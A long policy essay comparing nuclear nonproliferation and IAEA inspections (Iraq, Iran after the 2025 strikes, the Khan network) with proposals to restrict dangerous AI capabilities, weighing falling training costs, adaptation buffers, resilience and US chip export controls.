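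Spending per unit of work has fallen. From the mid-1980s until 2003, member states held the IAEA's regular budget roughly constant in real terms while its duties grew, and around 2021 the agency still said that its safeguards funding had not kept pace with demand. It has coped partly by becoming more efficient, for example by using cameras that transmit pictures to Vienna. It also accepts longer detection times in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity, which frees inspectors to work elsewhere. The fall in spending per unit of work could therefore mean either that inspection gets cheaper with scale or that the agency is checking less thoroughly than it would like.

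### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Inspectors can sample only the material that a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the fuel where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors could have checked every declared item instead of a sample and still found nothing wrong.

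After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying huge electromagnets away from a military base, while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The magnets were for separating uranium isotopes by a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient, so few people were watching for it. Inspectors also learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and turn it into a bomb before anyone could stop it. Visits every six months were much too infrequent for material the agency thought a state could convert within a month.

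Iraq's programme and North Korea's incomplete declarations in the early 1990s led to the Additional Protocol, as Allison and Herzog (2025) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The agency approved the model text in 1997. A state that adopts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and report exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. Joining is voluntary, and around 2021 the protocol was in force in 136 states, more than two thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

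The protocol changed the inspectors' task from checking a list to searching a whole country for hidden sites. The effort this takes depends on the size of the country and its industry, and on how well the government hides things. Inspectors can't calculate it with a sampling formula, because nobody knows how many hidden sites there are. Uranium enrichment is easier to find than weapon assembly because it requires large plants or leaves detectable traces. Allison and Herzog point out that the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory, which is why inspectors concentrate on the material.

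Inspectors have also needed tips. Wasil and colleagues describe how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which inspectors went in and found violations. Inspectors have been better at confirming suspicions than at raising them first, but having them is still much better than having none. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors revealed the work.

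### Iran since June 2025

A 2015 nuclear deal gave the IAEA extensive access in Iran. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran gradually reduced its cooperation. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops, so the agency had no complete count of Iran's centrifuges even before the war.

On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that same day. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Inspectors have still not seen the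 plant, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attacks. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that most of the stock survived but cannot verify its size or location. It normally aims to verify such material every month, but by December 2026 almost eighteen months had passed. If inspectors returned and found some of the uranium missing, they would struggle to tell whether Iran had hidden it or bombs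 had buried it.

Attempts to restore access have repeatedly failed. The agency and Iran agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement that November, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June. Later that month, after Washington and Tehran had signed a memorandum on ending the war, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected wider inspections to go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But inspectors did not enter any declared facility between June and September, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). In the following quarter they inspected only Bushehr (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran has 22 declared facilities, and 13 of them, including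 Bushehr's three units, were not hit in the strikes of June 2025, so damage cannot be the only reason for keeping inspectors out.

Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible after the attacks and under the threat of more. It also told member states in November that information from inspections could reach the United States, which sits on the agency's board, and help it choose targets. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) adds that Iran cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The worry has some basis, since an accurate inventory of a country's nuclear sites could also serve as a list of targets. But it doesn't explain why Iran dropped the Additional Protocol four years before the strikes, or why it left the agency's earlier questions unanswered. At the end of November Iran was still rejecting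 the agency's demands and asking it to condemn the attacks (ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

The political response has been slower than the inspections. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) describes how the Board kept putting off reporting Iran to the Security Council for more than a year after finding it in breach, to give it time to change course. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry dismissed the resolution as "fundamentally irrelevant" (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

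Inspectors lost track of the world's most worrying uranium stockpile because Iran refused them entry after two other states had bombed it, not because of how many states were under safeguards. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, so they probably reduced both Iran's nuclear capability and what outsiders could learn about it.

### The Khan network: when a buyer becomes a supplier

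Many of Iran's first centrifuges came from Pakistan, through the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan. In the early 1970s Khan, a metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm serving Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. Urenco's centrifuges are tall cylinders that spin fast enough to separate the lighter uranium isotope from the heavier one. At the end of 1975 Khan returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts, and he soon took charge of the country's enrichment programme.

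Pakistan could not make many of those parts, so Khan's agents bought them abroad, mostly as individual components. By the mid-1980s Pakistan was replacing its first centrifuge, the P-1, with a better model called the P-2, which left it with old equipment to spare. Khan and his agents, who knew the manufacturers, the shippers and the gaps in the law, began selling centrifuge equipment.

| Customer | Period | What the network offered or supplied | Outcome |
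|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | From 1987 | P-1 drawings and samples, later parts for about 500 P-1 centrifuges and drawings of the P-2 | An enrichment programme, secret until 2002 |
| Iraq | 1990 | An offer of a bomb design and help with enrichment | Iraq suspected a trap, and the Gulf War ended the contact |
| North Korea | Late 1990s onwards | About two dozen centrifuges | An enrichment plant, which it showed to American visitors in 2010 |
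| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 complete P-1 centrifuges, parts for 200 more, uranium gas and a bomb design; Libya also ordered 10,000 P-2s | Libya gave up its programme |

The network got past export controls by dividing the work among countries. A Malaysian factory made thousands of centrifuge parts, which its managers said they had thought were oil and gas equipment. Workshops in Turkey assembled electrical components, and a South African firm built the piping that would feed uranium gas through the Libyan centrifuges. Trading companies in Dubai received many of the goods and sent them on with the buyer falsely described. Officials in each country saw what looked like an ordinary order for a legal customer. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the treaty's ban on unsafeguarded exports did not apply to it.

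Each added supplier, port or buyer gives customs officers more possible routes to watch, because the numbers multiply. If ten countries can make the parts, five ports can forward them and four governments want to buy, there are 200 possible routes, and a sixth port would add 40. This count overstates the officers' work, because a few middlemen handled much of the trade and one informer among them could expose many routes at once.

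American and British intelligence agencies, rather than inspectors, exposed the network. They had been watching it for several years and had recruited people inside it. In October 2003, the owners of the *BBC China*, a German ship bound for Libya, diverted it to Italy at the agencies' request. Officials found crates of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory on board. Libya was already negotiating with London and Washington, and in December it announced it would give up its weapons programme. The documents and equipment it surrendered let the IAEA trace suppliers across several continents. Meanwhile, inspectors in Iran were finding traces of highly enriched uranium on parts that turned out to have come from Pakistan. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

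Of Khan's customers, only North Korea built a bomb, and its first bombs probably used plutonium from its own reactor. The network therefore may not have added a nuclear state, though it saved Iran years of work and gave North Korea a second route to bomb material. North Korea also became a supplier itself. American intelligence concluded that it had helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The formula for independent holders leaves out such supply chains, so it understates the risk from a holder that becomes a supplier.

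Suppliers may also become harder to spot. Allison and Herzog expect that 3D printing of the special steel used in centrifuge rotors, and AI models that can replace some scarce engineering expertise, will reduce the need for the conspicuous factories and foreign purchases that gave earlier programmes away. These tools improve steadily because ordinary businesses pay for them, whereas monitoring has tended to improve in jumps after scandals, with the Additional Protocol following Iraq and closer analysis of trade and shipping data following Khan. AI can also help detection, for example by searching satellite images. Allison and Herzog simulate how long detection, which starts well ahead, might keep its lead. Because they assume the starting values and growth rates, the simulations cannot show when hiding a programme becomes easier than finding one.

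## The 2025 proposal to deny powerful AI to rogue actors, and the falling-cost objection

The nuclear treaty and its inspections deal mainly with governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply nonproliferation to AI but aim it at terrorists and small pariah states, which they call rogue actors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. The main objection to their plan, which has no nuclear equivalent, is that any given AI capability gets much cheaper every year, so a control that keeps it from rogue actors today may not do so for long.

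### Why rogue actors and not great powers

Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence to restrain the great powers. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to spy on the project, corrupt the training, attack the power supply or, at worst, bomb the data centre. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It can hold even if both sides have advanced AI, as long as each has something to lose.

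Terrorists are less predictable, so the plan is to limit what they can do rather than influence what they want. Every additional holder whom nobody can deter raises the total risk.

Because the proposal targets rogue actors, Hendrycks and colleagues would accept security that stops well-funded terrorists, and insiders who want to publish a model on principle. They don't ask AI companies to keep their models safe from Chinese intelligence. They think that could take years of extreme effort and would make American companies lose much of their talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most of them. If a model could help make weapons of mass destruction, they think publishing its weights might be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower.

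The plan accepts a few more powerful holders to avoid a great many weak ones. That seems the right priority if the weak ones include people who want mass death. But the two groups are less separate than the plan assumes. A pariah state has cities and a ruler who wants to survive, so deterrence should work on it to some degree. A government that steals a model may also guard it poorly. The centrifuge designs that Khan took to Pakistan, for example, later reached Iran and Libya.

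### Three levers and their precedents

The plan uses three kinds of control, each with a precedent in the control of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

| Lever | What it protects | Weapons precedent | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute security | AI chips | Export controls on fissile material, chemical precursors and biological agents | Licences for chip sales, records of resales, inspections, chips that report their location |
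| Information security | Model weights and research ideas | Secrecy about weapon designs, with vetting of the people who know them | Background checks, fewer people with access to weights, an international ban on publishing the most dangerous ones |
| AI security | Hosted models that the public can use | DNA suppliers that screen orders for known pathogens | Training models to refuse, filters, identity checks, government testing |

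The proposed ban would cover any model as good at virology as an expert. Identity checks would let a company give virologists with a legitimate need access to abilities it withholds from new anonymous accounts. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They also suggest ways to measure progress, such as counting the advanced chips whose location is unknown and testing, in a controlled setting, whether amateurs can make a weapon with a model's help.

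The proposal recommends several layers of protection on hosted models because each layer misses some harmful requests. If three layers each stop 90% of harmful requests and fail independently, one request in a thousand gets through. If every trick that defeats one layer also defeats the other two, one in ten gets through. None of these layers helps once someone else has the model's weights.

The nuclear precedent is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as uniting powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, but the treaty's articles bind governments, many of which did not want the bomb anyway. Against terrorists, the plan has to rely on withholding technology, which in the nuclear case mainly delayed the spread of weapons. The paper also cites a closer precedent, the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped Russia secure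 its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. The former enemies cooperated because neither wanted the material to reach anyone else.

### When a technology should spread

Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrict only some AI. For any technology with both civilian and harmful uses, they first consider whether it helps attackers or defenders more. If it helps defenders more, they think it should spread widely. If it helps attackers more, their answer depends on how far the harm can reach. They call unrestricted spread debatable where the harm stays local, and would limit the number of holders where it can grow to a catastrophe.

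The 2025 proposal argues that attackers have the advantage in biology because a virus copies itself while researchers are looking for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. For infrastructure, it cites "patch lag", the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair. A power station or waterworks may run software for decades without repairs because it can't shut down or because the firm that wrote the software has gone out of business. Defenders also have to find every flaw, since an attacker needs only one.

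Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more hopeful in an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They observe that automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. In biology, they add, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which gives defenders several chances to intervene before anyone releases a germ.

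The two accounts of cyberattacks are easier to reconcile than they look, because the same tool for finding software flaws can favour the defender of a browser and the attacker of a waterworks. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that slow patching is much less of a problem for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. Kapoor and Narayanan list power grids, hospitals and schools among the places with poor defences.

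Attacks on infrastructure may also fall short of the paper's own standard for restriction. Suppose an attacker tries a thousand utilities, each with a 99% chance of resisting. The chance that all of them resist is about 0.004%, so the attacker will almost certainly breach at least one. But taking down one waterworks is a local disaster. It becomes a national one if many utilities run the same flawed software, or if the failure of one brings down others. A contagious germ can spread without either condition, which makes biology the stronger case for limiting access.

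Attackers may have the advantage in biology once a germ is loose, but that does not show how likely anyone is to make and release one. The paper cites AI systems that outperformed experts at answering virology questions, but making a weapon takes more than answering questions. The balance between attack and defence can also change. If suppliers screen every DNA order, or utilities repair software within a week, a technology that failed the test might later pass it.

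### Toner's objection

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, shares most of the worry behind the plan. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some groups would attempt them, and that society is not ready, but she does not think strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage the danger.

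Her argument depends on the difference between frontier capability, which costs more to reach each year, and a fixed level of capability, which costs less. Misuse by terrorists requires only a fixed level. Someone who wants help making smallpox needs a model good enough for that task, whether or not better ones exist.

To show what this does to a control regime, Toner imagines that advances in nuclear technology keep reducing how much uranium a small bomb needs and how enriched it must be. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive because they covered more people, and less effective because evading them got easier. Nuclear technology never developed like this, but she thinks AI does.

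Hendrycks and colleagues support chip controls with a chart showing a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and their performance. The correlation means that developers who use more compute tend to get better models, but it doesn't answer Toner's objection, because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance could still fall by next year.

Toner qualifies her objection. She thinks export controls on chips are realistic when aimed at frontier AI, because they can reduce the number of actors able to build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, though they can't stop someone from running eight in a basement. Features that let a chip report its location might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. She is much less confident that society could adapt to a loss of control over AI systems smarter than people. She also favours keeping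 new capabilities private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent, and doesn't mind if people call that nonproliferation.

That last concession narrows the dispute, because it means both sides favour a delay. Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, but in the 14 April 2025 version of their paper they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent defense" and gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. The two sides differ over how long the delay can last, how much intrusion it justifies, and whether it deserves more effort than the defences that are supposed to follow it.

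### How fast training gets cheaper

Suppose the cost of training a model with a given capability falls k-fold every year. The time it takes to drop from an initial cost to a rogue actor's budget is

years = ln(initial cost / budget) / ln(k)

A thousandfold fall in cost, from $100 million to $100,000, takes 6.3 years if k is 3 and 3 years if k is 10. A small business or a few determined people could raise $100,000.

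Most estimates of k measure the factor by which the compute needed for training falls each year as algorithms and data improve. The best current overview, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Anson Ho (2026), puts this factor at about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Over that range, the thousandfold fall takes from ten years to less than two. Ho and colleagues estimated 3 in 2024. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

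Higher estimates come from comparing models that reached the same score at different dates. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gets 16× or 60× per year this way, depending on how he averages the trends. His overall expectation is about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Chip performance per dollar is also improving, by 49% a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The cost of training therefore falls each year by a factor of 1.49 times the software factor. The table shows how long a thousandfold fall would take at that combined rate.

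| Estimate of yearly software gains | Software factor | Years, software gains only | Years, with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on algorithms, as Epoch AI reports them | 2.23 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Ho's best guess | 10 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Scher's overall expectation | 20 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

For comparison, McNamara's forecast of nuclear spread, quoted in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, allowed for at most a fivefold fall in cost. A fall of that size would take about eight months if cost fell tenfold each year (k = 10) and about a year and a half if it fell threefold each year (k = 3).

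The cost of training the leading models, by contrast, rises 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's trends page. If a frontier model costs $100 million today, matching it in three years would cost $100,000 at k = 10, while training a new frontier model would cost $4.3 billion. Each year, restricting frontier models would therefore mean watching fewer potential holders, while restricting models with today's capability would mean watching many more.

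### How much weight the figures can bear

These numbers are imprecise because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and models can score well on a test without being equally good at real work. The estimates are also based on general benchmarks, and nobody has published a comparable trend for the ability to help make a pathogen.

Part of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A rogue actor could make a similar saving only with access to a strong model, so companies may be able to slow the fall in cost for outsiders by preventing customers from distilling their models.

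Other gains grow with the size of the training run. In experiments that Ho describes, replacing an older kind of model with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 for a very small run and 26 for a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds more widely, improvements that help a large company will help a group with $100,000 much less. In that case, a constant k overstates the speed of the last part of the fall in cost. The formula also leaves out staff, data and failed attempts.

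These corrections mostly favour Hendrycks and colleagues, but they don't make a permanent ban workable. Even at k = 2, the cost of a fixed capability falls a thousandfold in a decade. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can still use much the same significant quantities as they did decades ago, because physics sets how much material a bomb needs.

The formula also shows how long a control delays a rogue actor. Suppose chip controls force the actor to pay smugglers or use worse chips, making training ten times as expensive. The delay is one year at k = 10 and 2.1 years at k = 3. If the controls only double the cost, the delay at k = 10 is less than four months. To delay the actor indefinitely, governments would have to raise its costs by another factor of k every year.

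### The cost of using a model

A separate figure describes the cost of getting answers from a trained model. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

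*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition between sellers and cheaper hardware, better algorithms accounted for only about a threefold fall a year.

These prices don't belong in the training formula. A company can lower its price per question by accepting less profit, which doesn't help someone who wants to train a model alone. Cheaper use matters once a rogue actor has a copy of the weights or has found a way past the safeguards on a hosted model, because the same budget then pays for more attempts.

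A rogue actor who can't afford to train a dangerous model can still get one if somebody else trains it and publishes it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how quickly the ability to train a model like GPT-3 spread. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in compute. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each organisation able to train a dangerous model has an independent 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is then 10% with one organisation and 95% with 29. On these assumptions, terrorists would probably get the capability long before they could train such a model themselves.

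### Adaptation buffers

As an alternative, Toner proposes using the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, defenders could train power grid operators, build new capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and plan how to recover. Her suggestions for biology include screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

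A buffer gets longer if the warning comes earlier or wide release comes later. Companies can provide earlier warning by testing how much a model helps people trying to make a weapon. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had just described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

The buffer may be short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several general measures. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capability at a few months at most. If biology follows the general pattern, the buffer that Toner saw opening in 2025 has probably closed.

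### Resilience

Resilience means being able to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. Bernardi and colleagues set out the options by following a harmful use of AI from start to finish. A developer builds a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and further damage follows. Nonproliferation acts on the spread. What they call adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on one of the later steps:

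- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier, for example by restricting the materials an attacker needs or by making punishment more likely.
- Defence keeps an attempt from succeeding, for example by finding and repairing the software flaw before an attacker uses it.
- Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, for example with backup power for hospitals.

Avoidance, defence and remedy reduce, respectively, the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. If each halves its factor, expected harm falls to an eighth, which would offset an eightfold increase in the number of attackers. Further spread would raise expected harm above its original level unless these measures kept improving.

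Bernardi and colleagues presented controls on AI and adaptation as complementary, like cutting carbon emissions and preparing for a warmer climate. They also made part of Toner's point before her, arguing that controls tied to an absolute level of capability would eventually cover small organisations and perhaps individual citizens, which they considered impractical and undesirable. They thought controls on whichever systems are most advanced at the time might remain feasible.

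Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, which proposes resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. In a later essay, they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. They also expect the restrictions to escalate, because a government trying to stop a capability from spreading permanently would have to restrict open-weight models, then hosted access, and perhaps the publication of research and the movement of researchers. They recall that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption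 became the basis of online banking and commerce.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. This is a serious difficulty for their position, because if Washington is too gridlocked to protect hospitals and waterworks, resilience may be the better policy and still not happen. They would answer that governments should learn to do ordinary policy well, but learning that also takes time.

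### When the defence takes longer than the buffer

Some defences cannot be ready within a year. Hendrycks and colleagues note that damaged power transformers can take years to replace and that some infrastructure software goes without repairs for decades. Bernardi and colleagues note that effective measures against smoking came decades after people widely understood its harm, and warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent enormous damage. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several threats arrive within a few years.

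This is the best argument for adding some nonproliferation to resilience, and it gets stronger as the number of holders grows. Suppose ten hostile actors hold a capability in one year and a hundred hold it in the next, and a good defence is ready at the end of the second year. Society is then exposed to 110 holder-years of danger. If nonproliferation delays the spread by one year and the defence still arrives on the original date, the exposure falls to ten holder-years. The delay removes 91% of the exposure because it removes the year with the most holders.

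The benefit disappears if nobody builds the defence, because the same people acquire the capability a year later and the danger returns. The benefit also shrinks if restrictions slow the defenders, for instance by keeping hospital security staff or vaccine researchers from using the best models. Giving defenders early access while withholding the model from everyone else would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide who counts as a defender.

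The argument supports delays that governments plan around a particular defence. A one-year delay has a clear purpose if suppliers can start screening DNA orders in that time. Delay is harder to justify if the necessary repairs will take fifteen years, because even a control that makes training a thousand times as expensive would add only three years at k = 10.

### Which differences from nuclear weapons matter here

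Objections to the nuclear comparison are usually broader than Toner's. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways: it has far more uses, its strategic value rises gradually with performance, and it has no essential ingredient that governments can withhold. These three points have quite different implications for whether risk grows with the number of actors who hold the technology.

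AI's wide usefulness makes denial more burdensome, since any restriction also falls on doctors, programmers and businesses. It also gives companies a reason to sell their models to as many people as possible. However, it doesn't make an additional terrorist with a dangerous model any less dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn add that other things, such as more physics graduates, also help countries acquire terrible weapons, and that nobody regulates degrees like weapons. But a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, while a copied model is immediately available to everyone who has the file.

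The nuclear bargain offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. Afina and Lewis point out that the IAEA's statute charges it with promoting nuclear energy as well as preventing military use. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes no comparable offer for rogue actors, and it is hard to imagine one that terrorists would accept.

Whether the value of AI is gradual matters mostly for competition between states. Even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas an army with slightly worse AI is only slightly worse off. For misuse, a threshold may matter more, namely whether a model gives a particular group the help it was missing. A better model elsewhere changes nothing for that group unless defenders use it. The gradual value of AI therefore weakens the nuclear comparison for great-power rivalry but leaves the worry about terrorists largely intact.

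The lack of an essential ingredient matters most, because it determines whether governments can limit the number of holders at all. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. Falling costs strengthen this objection, since even perfect control of an ingredient would be of little use to governments if a bomb needed less of it every year. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on national regulators and on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely used technologies. Such standards can make honest companies more careful, but terrorist groups will not follow them.

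Horowitz and Kahn accept, though, that export controls can give a country time before competitors catch up. Chips are the obvious target because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. They expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and they cite large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips as a sign that the existing controls are already being evaded.

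## AI chips: controlling and inspecting a physical input

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on the doubts Horowitz and Kahn raised. The controls have helped keep most of the world's AI computing power out of China. But smugglers have gotten hundreds of thousands of chips past the controls, and the number of companies able to train large models has still grown. If governments ever agreed to limit AI, inspectors would also most likely count chips.

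### How far a chip resembles enriched uranium

Like enriched uranium, advanced AI chips come from very few producers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a worldwide count of chips from just five suppliers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By January 2026 their chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

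Developers of the largest models also need chips in bulk. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 H100s three months at 40% of their peak speed. In one respect, chips are easier to account for than nuclear material, because each chip is a single object with a serial number. A nuclear plant's records seldom exactly match the amount of material measured there.

The comparison between chips and uranium fails when inspectors need to check how chips are used. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often work identically. Anyone checking for military uses would therefore have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. An inspector with the right detector can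 tell highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel, but no comparable instrument can tell from outside whether a chip is helping to design a vaccine or a pathogen.

The volume and growth of chip sales also make inspection difficult. The IAEA's inspectors track about 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material, and that total changes slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

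Chips go out of date, while uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years. Obsolescence helps a government that wants to keep a rival away from the frontier, because the rival has to keep buying new chips. It helps much less against someone who wants a fixed capability, because the compute required for that capability falls until old chips are good enough.

### The American controls from 2022 to 2026

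Washington began with chipmaking equipment and with particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. It then turned to the chips themselves. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

| Date | What the US government did |
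|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports to China of all chips above certain technical limits |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits and widened their scope |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a system of licences for the whole world |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
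| July 2025 | Lifted the H20 restriction, after which China limited imports itself |
| December 2025 | Allowed sales of the stronger H200 to China under licence |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies, added licences for five more countries and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule |

The Diffusion Rule came closest to nonproliferation in the nuclear sense. It would have sorted countries into tiers, limited the spread of chips everywhere instead of only to China and other adversaries, and controlled the export of some model weights. Chip companies and American allies protested, and the Trump administration dropped it within four months. Nuclear exporters had accepted limits more easily, partly because demand for reactors was fading, whereas demand for AI chips was growing fast.

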